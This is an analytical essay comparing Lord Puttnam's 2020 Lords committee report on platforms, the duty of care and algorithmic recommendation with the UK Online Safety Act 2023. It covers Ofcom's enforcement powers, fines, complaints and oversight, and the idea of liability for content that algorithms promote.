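# Lord Puttnam's 2020 committee report on platform accountability and algorithms, compared with the Online Safety Act 2023

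## The committee, its 2020 report and the Online Harms plan

*Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust*, published on 29 June 2020, is a report on online platforms and British democracy by a select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. David Puttnam, a film producer and Labour peer, chaired the committee. Three of its proposals concern the legal position of companies such as Facebook and Google. The committee called for a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm arising from their services, and expected the communications regulator, Ofcom, to enforce it. It also wanted platforms to be held responsible for content their algorithms recommend, and it called for algorithmic audits, which are structured tests of what an algorithm does, for example of whether it treats some groups of users worse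 than others. Parliament has since passed the Online Safety Act 2023 (the Act), which Ofcom enforces. The Act regulates search engines and "user-to-user" services, where people come across content that other users have posted.

The House appoints a select committee of its members to look into a subject. The committee calls for written evidence, questions witnesses and publishes its findings, but it can only make recommendations. Ministers owe the committee a reply, traditionally within two months according to WiredGov's *Lords COVID-19 Committee disappointed at Government's engagement with their work* (2021), but they may reject everything in the report.

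The House appointed this committee on 13 June 2019 "to consider democracy and digital technologies", a remit broad enough to include electoral law, local journalism and schooling as well as platforms. The thirteen peers who finished the inquiry included Conservatives, Labour members, Liberal Democrats and a crossbencher. Their work was interrupted in September 2019, when the government suspended Parliament, which the Supreme Court found unlawful. The committee then lapsed for the December general election, and its last sessions moved online because of the pandemic. It still took 83 written submissions, heard 66 witnesses and made 45 recommendations. Holmes (2020), one of the Conservative members, wrote on publication day that the "cross-party committee" had approved every detail unanimously. The peer who opened a later Lords debate on the report said that Puttnam had "charmed, argued and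 occasionally cajoled" his colleagues into agreement (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The unanimity gave the recommendations political weight, but it does not strengthen the evidence behind them.

### Platforms and how they choose what to show

The committee defined a platform as an intermediary between its customers and content that it did not create and usually did not pay for. Google indexes pages that exist elsewhere on the web, while Facebook, Twitter and YouTube host user-generated content, meaning the posts, comments, photographs and videos that users upload.

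A large platform holds far more material than anyone could view, so it uses a recommender system, a set of algorithms that selects and orders the content each user sees. In a box of definitions near the start of the report, the committee attributed the problems with these systems to how platforms make money. Advertising funds the largest platforms, and advertisers pay for attention, so the company gains when users stay longer. It therefore collects data on each user's past behaviour, uses the data to estimate what will hold that user's attention next, and ranks the likeliest items highest. If an alarming falsehood holds attention better than a dull correction, the system ranks the falsehood higher, even if nobody at the company wanted that result or has read the post.

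From this mechanism the committee drew the premise that ranking and recommending are "de facto editorial decisions", and much of the report depends on it. A newspaper editor who picks the front page and a recommender system that fills the top of a feed do have a comparable effect on what people learn that day. But the editor has read the story, while a platform's engineers choose the goal and training data of a system that then sorts millions of items they have never seen, differently for each user. They make editorial choices about kinds of content and only rarely about a particular post. The committee stated the premise as a definition and did not argue for it there, but the difference between editors and engineers matters a good deal once somebody proposes to attach legal responsibility to ranking and recommending.

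In the same box, the committee conceded that people had used WhatsApp to spread "concerning content" even though it had neither advertising nor algorithmic recommendation. Better recommender systems would therefore not remove the whole problem.

Much of the committee's concern was about harmful but legal content, which may do damage but is not an offence to post. The main examples are misinformation and disinformation. The philosopher Baroness O'Neill of Bengarve told the committee that someone who says the moon is made of blue cheese spreads misinformation if they believe it and disinformation if they know it is false. The committee used "misinformation" wherever the intent was unclear.

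### Where the duty of care came from

The duty of care was proposed more than two years before Puttnam's committee reported. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, began publishing the proposal in February 2018 as blog posts for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. Woods and Perrin (2019) gathered the work into one document, *Online harm reduction*. They observed that everything on a social media service results from the company's decisions about software, terms of service and spending on enforcement. The company has in effect built a public space, and British law has long made the owners of physical spaces and workplaces responsible for the safety of the people in them. Woods and Perrin modelled their proposal on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which sets the objective of reducing harm and leaves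 employers to work out how to meet it.

The regulator and the company would first agree on how to measure a harm. They would measure it, the company would spend money on reducing it, and they would measure it again. If the figure did not fall, or if the company refused to cooperate, the regulator could impose penalties. Individuals would have no right to sue for a breach. Woods and Perrin wanted Ofcom to be the regulator because a new body would take time to set up. Perrin was not neutral on this question, since the document describes him as "a driving force behind the creation of OFCOM", but the argument about delay does not depend on his neutrality.

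An obvious objection was that research had mostly shown a correlation between social media use and harm, not causation. Woods and Perrin accepted this but appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a government may act on good but incomplete evidence when certainty would come too late. That principle is a defensible basis for asking companies to assess and reduce risks, but a much weaker one for banning particular kinds of speech. Woods and Perrin intended their scheme to regulate the design of services rather than individual posts.

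Their public-space analogy also fits poorly with the premise Puttnam's committee later adopted, that recommendation is editorial. Earlier debates were about whether a platform was a publisher, responsible for what it carries, or a mere conduit, like a telephone line. Woods told another Lords committee that a duty of care avoided some of the questions about making platforms liable for other people's content. Puttnam's committee accepted the duty, but its editorial premise raised the publisher question again.

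The other body was the Lords Communications Committee, which published *Regulating in a digital world* on 9 March 2019. It credited Woods and Perrin and recommended a duty of care on services that host and curate content open to the public. It proposed that Ofcom enforce the duty "in the first instance" and accepted that a new regulator might eventually be needed. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and campaigner for children's safety online, sat on both committees.

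A month later ministers adopted the idea in the *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), which set out the law the UK Government intended to propose. The plan included a statutory duty on companies to take reasonable steps to keep users safe and to tackle illegal and harmful activity on their services. The duty would also protect people who don't use a service, such as someone whose intimate images are shared without consent on a site they have never joined. In its *written evidence (DAD0087)* to Puttnam's committee, the Carnegie UK Trust called the plan "a variant of the Carnegie model".

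An independent regulator would issue codes of practice setting out steps a platform could take to meet its legal duties, covering its systems and procedures, its technology, and the training and support of its moderators. A company could depart from a code if it could show the regulator that its own method would work at least as well. Where no code existed, the duty would still apply. Ministers expected more of companies with greater resources, and they expected stricter action on illegal content than on harmful but legal content. They listed disinformation among the harms in scope but also promised that the regulator would not police truth and accuracy online. It is not obvious how a regulator could do much about disinformation without policing accuracy to some extent.

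The consultation drew more than 2,400 responses, some from people worried about free expression. Ministers published an initial response in February 2020, also titled *Online Harms White Paper* (2020). They promised not to make companies remove specific pieces of legal content. Companies would decide what legal material to accept from adults, say so clearly in their terms, and apply those terms consistently. The duty would apply only to businesses that let users share content or interact, which ministers estimated to be fewer than 5 per cent of UK businesses. Ministers were "minded" to appoint Ofcom as regulator, meaning they preferred it but had not yet decided. They cited its experience with the BBC, its existing relationships with large communications companies, and the time saved by using an established regulator.

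Puttnam's committee assumed that Ofcom would be the regulator and presented its recommendations as fitting within the White Paper's framework. If ministers dropped the plan, the committee added, the recommendations should stand on their own and go to another suitable regulator. The committee wanted to add three things to the framework. It asked that the duty cover harm to democracy as well as harm to particular people, that platforms be responsible for what their algorithms promote, and that they carry out audits overseen by a regulator. Some of this had been proposed before. Woods and Perrin had already included democracy in their list of harms, and the White Paper would have let the regulator ask for explanations of algorithms and for the means to test them.

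### Why the committee did not rely on competition

There would be less need for a regulator if dissatisfied users could simply leave. Vint Cerf, a vice-president of Google, told the committee that nobody is forced to use Google's search engine and that people can go to another. The committee accepted that this argument was plausible in theory for search but rejected it for YouTube and Facebook. People join Facebook partly because their friends are on it. They upload videos to YouTube because the viewers are there, and the viewers come for the videos. Economists call this a network effect. A rival with better rules starts with neither the friends nor the videos, so a user who objects to the way Facebook ranks posts gives up a great deal by leaving.

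The committee backed this reasoning with figures on the companies' size. The research firm eMarketer estimated that Facebook and Google together took 68.5 per cent of the UK digital advertising market in 2019. According to Ofcom, 92 per cent of the UK's online population used YouTube and 89 per cent used Facebook. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, had expressed concern that the two companies' size and access to data meant potential rivals could no longer compete with them on equal terms.

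These numbers do not all support the point equally well. The advertising share measures power over advertisers and over the newspapers that compete for the same money, but it is weak evidence about whether a user can switch. The usage figures count slightly against the point. If 92 per cent use one service and 89 per cent the other, at least 81 per cent use both, so having an account on one large platform does not stop people from joining another. The committee also said that TikTok, then used by about one in seven older children, "may well become" dominant, so a newcomer could evidently still break into the market.

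The committee's own account of the business model provides a better reason to doubt competition as a remedy. A new platform funded by advertising also has to win attention, so it has the same motive to promote whatever holds people longest, and perhaps a stronger one while it is trying to grow. More competition might give users more platforms to choose from without making any of them safer. The evidence supports the committee's conclusion that relying on competition alone would be "wholly insufficient". The committee wanted regulation to cover smaller platforms as they grew. It still saw a role for competition policy, and asked the Competition and Markets Authority for a full investigation of platforms' control over digital advertising.

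The committee also appealed to public opinion. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a body that advised the government, had found that 61 per cent of the public favoured government regulation of online targeting, a term that covers algorithmic recommendation, while 17 per cent favoured self-regulation. The campaign group Avaaz told the committee that 81 per cent thought platforms should be accountable if they recommended fake news to millions of people. Few people would be likely to answer no to the Avaaz question, and Avaaz was campaigning on the subject. The Centre's poll, which offered self-regulation as a real alternative, shows public demand for government action, though not for any particular law.

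### From the report to the Act

When the committee reported, the government had been working on online harms since a consultation paper of October 2017. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, gave evidence to the committee on 12 May 2020. According to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Lord German told her the children's charity NSPCC estimated that the online harms bill might not get through Parliament until 2023. When he pressed her for a timetable, Dinenage said she had hoped to publish the full response to the White Paper consultation over the summer but now hoped to publish it by the end of the year. She would not commit to a date for the bill. Five months earlier, Carnegie had also feared that the bill might not pass until 2023.

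The committee called the delay "unacceptable" and warned that the law might not take effect until late 2023 or 2024. It told the government to introduce legislation within a year. Ministers replied to the report on 1 September 2020, according to the UK Parliament's *Democracy and Digital Technologies* list of publications. That December they presented their full response to the White Paper consultation, which confirmed a binding duty of care overseen by Ofcom (Parallel Parliament, 2020). The government published a draft bill in May 2021, within the committee's one-year deadline, but did not introduce the bill itself until March 2022.

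The committee ceased to exist when it published its report, as committees of this kind do, and Puttnam had retired from the Lords before the House debated the report on 11 March 2022. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, the minister who answered, admitted that the debate had been "too long in coming", according to extracts in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology (Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee Report)* (2022).

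The Act became law when it received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. Its main duties could not take effect until Ofcom had written the codes of practice, so they began later than even the committee had feared. The duties on illegal content, which apply to every regulated user-to-user service, took effect on 17 March 2025, and the duties to protect children on 25 July 2025. The Act also gives extra duties to a class of large user-to-user services, called Category 1 services.

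## The duty of care and Ofcom's powers to enforce it

### Who owes the duty

Talita de Souza Dias, a research fellow in law at Oxford, told MPs in September 2021 that a duty of care makes a platform responsible for the measures it took, whereas "intermediary liability" makes it responsible for the content itself. Dias thought the duty of care much the better approach, according to the House of Commons' *Online safety and online harms* (2021).

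Puttnam's committee accepted the White Paper's proposals to cover only services that carry user-generated content and to apply a sliding scale of expectations to them. According to the House of Lords report, Sarah Connolly, a civil servant in the department responsible, told the committee that the regulator would also expect more of a company that promises users a restricted, safe environment than of one that advertises robust conversation.

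The Act covers user-to-user services and search engines of every size, including foreign ones that have many UK users or aim at the UK market. It also requires sites that publish their own pornography to keep children out. This partly met an objection Baroness Kidron raised in December 2020, when ministers planned to regulate only user-generated content. She warned that companies would redesign themselves to fall outside the law instead of preventing harm, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Harms Consultation* (2020). Some services, including email, are still exempt, so companies could still redesign themselves to avoid the law.

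The committee wanted platforms to remain responsible for harms that no code of practice covered. Karim Palant of Facebook had told it that he hoped for repeated conversations with the regulator before any fines. The committee thought this might be the right approach, but it did not want the lack of a code to become an excuse. Under the Act, a platform that follows Ofcom's codes counts as having met the duties they cover, and it may choose other measures if those also meet the duties. This gives companies certainty, but a gap in a code can easily leave users unprotected, because a platform that has done everything in the code has little legal reason to do more.

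Parliament gave Ofcom the job of enforcement, as the committee had assumed it would. The committee worried that regulators might not attract people who understood the technology. Kevin Bakhurst of Ofcom said that specialists would come for a couple of years because a regulatory post looked good on a CV. But Tony Close, who gave evidence as an Ofcom director, had left for Facebook by the time the committee reported. The committee also doubted that Ofcom could fund this work by charging the industry, as it does in other sectors, and suggested using fines and a levy on digital companies. Parliament still chose industry fees, which the larger regulated companies pay.

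### Harm to a person and harm to democracy

Officials wanted the duty to cover harm to individuals only. Connolly told the committee that ministers were keen to keep the scope narrow, and that reducing harm to individuals would benefit the wider public anyway. Close saw a spectrum between individual and societal harm, with no clear dividing line. He pointed out that false information about coronavirus can harm both the person who believes it and society.

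The committee also argued that a person who loses a democratic right, such as free expression, suffers a real harm as an individual. If the law defined "individual harm" broadly enough to include such losses, it said, the White Paper's framework would already cover most of the committee's concerns.

The best evidence for this argument concerned abuse. Researchers at the University of Liverpool told the committee that a majority of MPs received abuse online, much of it misogynistic or racist. Peter Hopkins and his colleagues found that young Muslims in the UK who engaged with democracy through social media also met racist and Islamophobic abuse, which left them feeling more marginalised and less inclined to take part. In such cases, it is possible to identify who has been pushed out of public debate by abuse.

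The argument is weaker for misinformation. Suppose a million people read a false story about how officials count votes. They can all still speak and vote, so it is hard to say which right any of them has lost, even if the public as a whole now trusts the result less. The committee also went beyond its argument when it recommended a duty to prevent "generic harm to our democracy" in addition to specific harm to an individual. The extra words add nothing if harm to democracy always consists of harm to individuals. If it is something more, the committee needed a separate argument for it and did not give one.

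The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objected to this phrase. In *Winners, losers, and unanswered questions*, it complained that the committee had given no examples of generic harm and warned of "potential for both abuse and mundane bungling". It argued that social media companies would be the first to decide what counted and would remove lawful political speech to protect themselves. The group preferred courts and independent, non-state regulation.

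The complaint about examples is a little harsh, since the committee did describe the abuse of MPs and the spread of conspiracy theories about 5G. But it never said where generic harm begins or how Ofcom would measure it. Woods and Perrin's scheme depends on measurement, and nobody had proposed a way to measure harm to democracy. The objection about limits is therefore right about the recommendation as the committee worded it.

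Alan Renwick, a professor of democratic politics at University College London who gave evidence to MPs alongside Dias, suggested a narrower version. He proposed amending the Bill to recognise misinformation and disinformation as harms to democracy. Ofcom would have had to weigh these harms with other considerations when drafting its codes, but it would not have had an open-ended duty to protect democracy.

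Ministers adopted neither version. When Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, questioned the focus on individuals in December 2020, Baroness Barran replied for the government that the number of people affected would be relevant to the penalty. A month later, after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Puttnam complained in *The violence in Washington shows the government must bring tech giants into line* that ministers had not mentioned a duty of care towards democracy.

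Puttnam returned to the point before MPs in September 2021, saying that the committee had anticipated the Capitol attack and that the government had responded as though the attack had never happened. That criticism can fairly apply only to the draft Bill of May 2021, because ministers had replied to the committee four months before the attack. He also predicted that leaving out harm to groups would lead to endless judicial review, and that the courts would take ten or twenty years to settle what Parliament should have settled at the start. But a duty to prevent undefined harm to democracy would have led to at least as much legal dispute.

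The Act imposes several separate duties instead of the one broad duty the committee wanted. All regulated services must assess and reduce the risk from illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from certain legal material, such as content that encourages suicide or eating disorders. The Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm, so damage to an institution does not count.

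Two criminal offences address some of what the committee had in mind. The Act created the false communications offence, which makes it a crime to send a message, without a reasonable excuse, knowing it is false and intending it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to people likely to see it. The foreign interference offence, from the National Security Act 2023, covers certain conduct for or on behalf of a foreign power, including misrepresentation, that aims to manipulate how people take part in British politics. The Online Safety Act makes this a "priority" offence, so platforms must take steps to stop people from encountering such content rather than only responding to complaints.

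The regime therefore does cover harm to democracy as such, but mainly where a foreign state is involved. If someone in Britain with no link to a foreign power invents a story after an election that officials rigged the count, and wants only to discredit the result, neither offence is likely to apply. People who pass the story on believing it to be true do not commit the false communications offence either.

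The Act also requires Category 1 services to consider the importance of free expression when they decide whether to remove "content of democratic importance", meaning content intended to contribute to political debate in the UK. Renwick feared that the equivalent clause in the draft Bill would protect deliberate political falsehoods and so make matters worse. He and Dias also asked why political and journalistic content should have privileges that other people's speech lacked. Renwick's fear seems overstated, because the Act requires services to weigh free expression but does not forbid removal. However, this duty does nothing to discourage falsehood. To deal with that, the Act requires Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation, which has no power over platforms.

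### The end of the duties on legal content for adults

In March 2022, ministers still intended to go further, and Lord Parkinson assured peers that the Bill covered misinformation and disinformation. According to Parallel Parliament's record, he said it applied to illegal content, content harmful to children and "certain types of legal content" harmful to adults. Category 1 services would have had to assess the risk from types of legal content that ministers had listed, and state in their terms of service how they would treat that content.

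In July 2021 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the plans for legal but harmful content threatened freedom of speech and would be ineffective, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Government publishes its response to the House of Lords Communications Committee's report*. The committee supported duties to remove illegal content and protect children, which is close to what the Act eventually required. Dias told MPs that high fines and vague definitions would lead companies to "err on the side of censorship", mostly by using algorithms that cannot read context.

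Baroness Fox of Buckley, an unaffiliated peer, made the objection most fully in the debate on Puttnam's report. She argued that "misinformation" had become a political term that officials used to silence people who questioned them. Her main example was the theory that Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. She said that platforms and the scientific establishment had for months called this theory dangerous misinformation, although some scientists privately thought it plausible (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The example is a good one, because a regulator that had relied on expert opinion in 2020 might have pressed platforms to suppress a claim that people could reasonably hold. It is a stronger argument against official rulings on disputed questions than against a rule that a platform must publish its own policy and follow it.

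Michelle Donelan, who became Culture Secretary in September 2022, dropped the duties on harmful but legal speech that November. She said she was protecting free speech, because companies facing large fines might remove lawful posts to be safe. A platform could have complied by stating that it would leave the material up, so the duties were probably less of a danger to free speech than critics feared, but they probably also offered limited protection. Even so, an official list of such speech would have put companies under pressure to remove it, however the duty was worded.

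Two weaker requirements on Category 1 services took its place. These services must offer adults tools to see less of certain legal content, such as material that promotes self-harm or abuses people for their race or religion, but the listed kinds do not include misinformation. They must also apply their own terms of service consistently. Ofcom can therefore enforce a platform's ban on false claims about elections only while the platform keeps that ban in its terms.

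The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later examined misinformation and harmful algorithms. It found "major holes" in the UK's online safety regime and called the regime "already out of date", according to Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*.

### What a breach can cost

On fines, Parliament went further than the committee had asked. The committee proposed a maximum of 4 per cent of a company's global turnover. By December 2020 ministers were planning for 10 per cent. The Act allows Ofcom to fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Regulations define qualifying revenue, which can be narrower than total turnover. For three imaginary companies whose revenue all qualifies, the maximums are:

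| Annual revenue | Committee's maximum (4 per cent) | Act's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million | £80,000 | £18 million |
| £180 million | £7.2 million | £18 million |
| £100 billion | £4 billion | £10 billion |

The Act's two limits, £18 million and 10% of revenue, are equal for a company with revenue of £180 million. Above that level, the Act's maximum is two and a half times the committee's. The difference is much greater for small companies. A firm with revenue of £2 million could in theory face a fine of nine times its annual revenue. Ofcom must keep penalties proportionate, so the £18 million limit matters mainly for companies that earn little but do serious damage, since a percentage alone would hardly deter them.

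Ofcom's early fines were far below these limits. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer requests for information. The largest fine by the end of that year was £1 million, against AVS Group, for failing to put effective age checks on its pornography sites. That is one-eighteenth of the lower maximum. None of the fines in 2025 was against a large social media company.

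Puttnam doubted that fines of any size would be enough. He told MPs that he had sat on more than a dozen boards, and that directors took notice when they learned they were personally responsible. A large company, he argued, could leave a fine to its auditors, charge it against tax and perhaps even insure against it. He was probably wrong about the tax, since UK rules generally do not let a business deduct a regulatory penalty, but his point about directors does not depend on it. In his lecture that October, he compared social media companies with the American tobacco firms, which had paid more than $200 billion without anyone acknowledging personal responsibility (Puttnam, 2021, *Lord Puttnam announces retirement from House of Lords*).

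Barran, a minister, said in 2020 that the Bill would contain a power to introduce criminal liability for directors later, but that the government would rather give companies a chance to fix their problems themselves. Parliament made the final law tougher. Senior managers can commit an offence if their company fails to comply with Ofcom's requests for information. Company officers can also be prosecuted if the company ignores an Ofcom decision on protecting children and they consented to the failure or caused it by neglect. The Act creates no comparable liability for harm to adults from misinformation, which was Puttnam's main concern.

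The committee's other proposed sanction was to let Ofcom make internet service providers block platforms that repeatedly failed to comply. Under the Act, Ofcom must apply to a court, which can order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a service. If that would not be enough, the court can order internet providers or app stores to restrict access to it. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible addition, because blocking a platform also silences users who have done nothing wrong.

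### Where a user can appeal

The White Paper offered users a right of appeal against a platform's decisions but left the regulator out of individual cases. The committee doubted that this would work. In a poll by Doteveryone, a think tank on responsible technology, about a quarter of the public said they had reported something online and nothing had happened. Facebook was setting up an Oversight Board to hear final appeals, but had promised to accept only its rulings on individual pieces of content and could ignore its wider advice.

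The committee proposed an independent ombudsman whose decisions would bind platforms and set standards for later cases. Ofcom would adjudicate on those standards. The ombudsman would not be able to stop a platform from removing content if it had due cause. This limit protected the platform's right not to host material it found objectionable, but some users whose lawful posts were removed would gain nothing by appealing.

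Caroline Dinenage, then the digital minister, objected that the number of complaints could overwhelm an ombudsman. The committee replied that the size of a problem does not remove the need to tackle it. The ombudsman could choose the cases where a ruling would do the most good, and better moderation would reduce the number that reached it. The committee also quoted a Facebook manager who had told the researcher Tarleton Gillespie that no case is unique on a large enough network. If the same disputes recur, one ruling can settle thousands of them.

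Letting the ombudsman pick the most important cases answers the objection about volume, but it would make the ombudsman resemble a court for test cases, and most complainants would still get no decision of their own. Precedent also works badly where context matters. The committee itself cited a Holocaust photograph, which means something different when a survivor posts it than when a neo-Nazi does.

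Parkinson also objected in 2022 that handing complaints to an ombudsman might discourage companies from taking responsibility for them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already suggested an ombudsman that would take only complaints the user and the platform had failed to resolve between themselves. The platform would therefore still have to deal with each complaint first.

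Parliament did not create the ombudsman. The Act requires platforms to run complaints procedures that are easy to use and lead to appropriate action. Users can complain about illegal content and challenge the removal of their posts or the suspension of their accounts. Ofcom checks whether the procedures work but does not decide individual cases. Dias had told MPs that an internal procedure is private and not independent, and that users needed explicit access to the courts. The Act goes a small way towards this by requiring platforms to tell users, in their terms of service, about their right to sue if a platform removes their content in breach of those terms. Ministers can also require Category 1 services to use outside dispute resolution once Ofcom has reported on how complaints procedures are working.

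An approved organisation can use a "super-complaint" to bring Ofcom evidence of wider problems that harm users or seriously damage free expression. Dinenage had mentioned super-complaints to the committee as a way for Ofcom to spot new problems. The government made the detailed rules in 2025. According to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025*, the government made it easier for new expert organisations to qualify and dropped a requirement to notify Ofcom in advance. A super-complaint cannot restore an individual's account, but it could expose a pattern of bad moderation more efficiently than thousands of separate appeals.

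### Who watches Ofcom

Because Ofcom's decisions would affect free expression, the committee wanted Parliament to supervise the regulator, with little involvement from ministers. The committee cited Singapore, where a law let the government remove information it judged false and against the public interest. The law was first used against posts critical of the government.

The report's solution was a joint committee of both Houses on which the government could never have a majority. It would scrutinise every code of practice and ensure that Ofcom had enough money for its online work. It would also set the ombudsman's budget and could veto the appointment of the ombudsman's chief executive. It was modelled on the Speaker's Committee, which gives the Electoral Commission some protection from political pressure by setting its budget. The joint committee would not hear appeals against Ofcom's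 decisions.

When MPs asked Puttnam whether the draft Bill provided enough parliamentary oversight, he said it did not do so at all. Renwick was particularly concerned about a clause that let ministers direct changes to Ofcom's codes to make them match government policy. The Act limits this power to exceptional reasons, such as national security or public health. Ofcom sends each draft code to the Secretary of State, who puts it before Parliament. Either House normally has 40 days to reject the code but cannot amend it. Ministers can also set strategic priorities for Ofcom.

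Lord Lipsey told the Lords in 2022 that Parliament had already acted on the proposal for a joint committee, "to remarkable effect". He meant the temporary joint committee that examined the draft Bill, which had a different job from the one proposed. The government refused to support a permanent committee. MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee had recommended that it refuse, according to *MPs urge clarity on ‘costly’ new Online Safety Bill scrutiny*, a Politics.co.uk article. They already scrutinised this area, so they had a practical reason to object to duplication and also an interest in protecting their own role. Existing select committees can question Ofcom and publish criticism, but they don't control its budget and can't veto its codes.

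The committee's own report shows how little a select committee can do when ministers are unreceptive. Puttnam called the government's response of September 2020 "lamentable" and complained to MPs that it addressed the recommendations but not the evidence behind them. In his lecture he said it read as if a robot had written it. Lord Mitchell, another member, suggested in the 2022 debate that a junior official had been told to "Write 25 pages and say nothing". Both men were disappointed by the response to their own report, but they had a case. When Lord Bassam of Brighton asked the minister how many of the 45 recommendations the government supported, Parkinson's reply contained no number.

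The House continued to pursue the matter after the Act passed. In January 2024 it published *Letter from the Senior Deputy Speaker to the Rt Hon Michelle Donelan* (UK Parliament, 2024), which concerned Puttnam's committee. A junior minister, Saqib Bhatti, replied for the department in March in *Letter from Saqib Bhatti MP, Parliamentary Under Secretary of State* (Bhatti, 2024). That May, in reply to a written question about people who imitate reputable sources online, Bhatti said that the Act would tackle "illegal disinformation and misinformation" (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2024). The committee had wanted the law to cover legal misinformation as well.

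## Responsibility for content that algorithms recommend

The committee accepted that platforms could host harmful but legal content, but it wanted them to be responsible for such content once they promoted it. Its two recommendations on this do not quite match. The first was that Ofcom's codes of practice should follow the principle that platforms are "liable for the content they rank, recommend or target to users". The second was that the Bill should let Ofcom hold platforms responsible for content they recommend once it reaches "a specific level of virality" or if it comes from users with large audiences.

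The first recommendation contains no threshold. Algorithms rank almost everything in a feed, so on its own it would cover nearly every harmful post that anyone saw there. The committee evidently meant something narrower. It said in the House of Lords report that platforms need not take responsibility for all content, only for what they "spread at scale". It gave no figure for that scale and left Ofcom to choose the threshold, although the proposal depends on it. The committee expected more of large platforms, wanted earlier action on more serious harms, and thought services that pay their creators should take far more responsibility for what those creators post. Some variation in the threshold makes sense, because 100,000 views is a lot on a small forum and very little on YouTube.

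The committee was also unclear about who could hold a platform to account. "Liable" usually suggests that a victim can sue, but the committee described only penalties imposed by Ofcom, and said in its summary that platforms should face sanctions over their output "as other broadcasters do". It probably meant that Ofcom could fine platforms as it fines broadcasters for programmes that break its rules, without viewers receiving damages. The comparison with broadcasters has the same weakness as the one with newspaper editors, because usually nobody at the platform has seen the post.

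In one workable version, a moderator would check any post that reached a threshold number of views, and the platform would be in breach only if it went on recommending harmful material. The committee came close to this when it said platforms should make sure widely shared content is not harmful "before it can do further damage".

### Free speech and free reach

Jennifer Cobbe, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gave the committee its main argument. If only ten people see a conspiracy theory video, she said, it is not a public policy issue. It becomes one when the platform's recommender system shows it to a large audience alongside a lot of similar content. She therefore favoured regulating recommendation. If a platform stops recommending the video but leaves it on the site, people can still search for it or share it directly, so this restricts expression less than removal does.

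Cristian Vaccari, a professor of political communication at Loughborough University, distinguished free speech from free reach. He thought people should be allowed to post distasteful things, but found it much more questionable whether those posts should spread as virally as others.

This distinction is useful because nobody has a right to a place at the top of a stranger's feed, and any system that ranks posts has to put some of them lower down. But demotion can have nearly the same effect as removal. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told MPs that down-ranking could reduce engagement with content by up to 80 to 90 per cent, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State* (2026). The figure supports Cobbe's view that platforms control how far a post travels. It also means that a speaker whose post is demoted by mistake can lose most of their audience,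 perhaps without ever finding out.

The committee also appealed to John Stuart Mill, who thought that people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. The committee doubted that social media was more like the press than like the mob. But Mill's example fits poorly with a threshold based on audience size, because a newspaper may have far more readers than the mob has members. The speech outside the house is punishable because violence may follow at once, and a regulator cannot tell from the number of views whether that is likely.

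The committee's case was stronger for creators whom platforms pay. Felix Kjellberg, known as PewDiePie, had 105 million YouTube subscribers, many of them children. He had paid people to hold up a sign saying "Death to all Jews" and shown them doing it. Some creators earned millions of pounds a year from advertising, and platforms paid a few of them tens of millions for exclusive content. A platform knows which creators it pays and shares in the proceeds, and there are few enough of these very large creators for staff to review their work. These are good reasons to give platforms special responsibility for such creators' content, even without any finding about algorithms.

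It does not apply to everyone with a large following. The committee cited the boxer Amir Khan and the actor Woody Harrelson, who had posted material on Instagram linking 5G to COVID-19, but it gave no evidence that Instagram paid either of them. The committee also used such cases as evidence that platforms encourage extreme content. They show that popular people posted falsehoods, but Khan's followers had chosen to follow him, so it is unclear how much the recommender system added to his audience.

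Index on Censorship, a group that campaigns for free expression, had warned that the Online Harms plans would restrict speech on far broader grounds than existing law does, possibly including speech that democracy needs. The committee replied that other standards mattered besides free expression, citing Baroness O'Neill's view that accuracy and honesty count too and that people who invoke Mill often forget the listener. It also relied on Cobbe's point that the content would stay online.

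That answers the objection to removal, but a platform that is liable for what it recommends has a reason to demote anything doubtful. It could avoid the risk of a fine by recommending no posts about vaccines, even accurate ones. The objection was still being raised in 2025, when the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch argued in its *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* that government should focus on upholding the law online while protecting free expression and privacy.

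### Judging the system or the result

Facebook and Twitter wanted regulators to examine how platforms work rather than what appears on them. Facebook argued that rules aimed at specific metrics could create perverse incentives. For example, if the law punished a platform for every harmful post above a certain number of views, the platform might slow a post's spread just before it reached that number or define "harmful" as narrowly as it could. Katy Minshall of Twitter called Facebook's point compelling and said regulators should look more broadly at systems and processes.

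The committee replied that good practice might not be enough, because several witnesses, including Alaphia Zoyab of Avaaz, had blamed the business model for the harm. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had acknowledged that people engage disproportionately with sensational material, but said this was also true of cable news and tabloids and that Facebook was working to reduce it. The committee pointed to press accounts that platforms had known about the problem and been reluctant to make all the necessary changes. Vint Cerf of Google had said that some failures occurred because machine learning can be brittle. The committee accepted this, but did not see why a regulator should have to suggest the improvements.

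That is a fair reply to Cerf, but it does not settle which approach is better, because regulating processes also leaves the platform responsible for improving them. Suppose that a million posts a year pass the threshold on a large platform, that 1 per cent of them are harmful, and that reviewers catch 99 per cent of the harmful ones. The platform still recommends 100 harmful posts. If it were liable for each post, it would have committed 100 breaches, whereas under process regulation Ofcom would judge the system and ask whether a 99 per cent success rate is good enough and what drawbacks a higher rate would have. The platform could reduce the 100 to 10 by demoting everything its reviewers were unsure about, but this would also demote many harmless posts.

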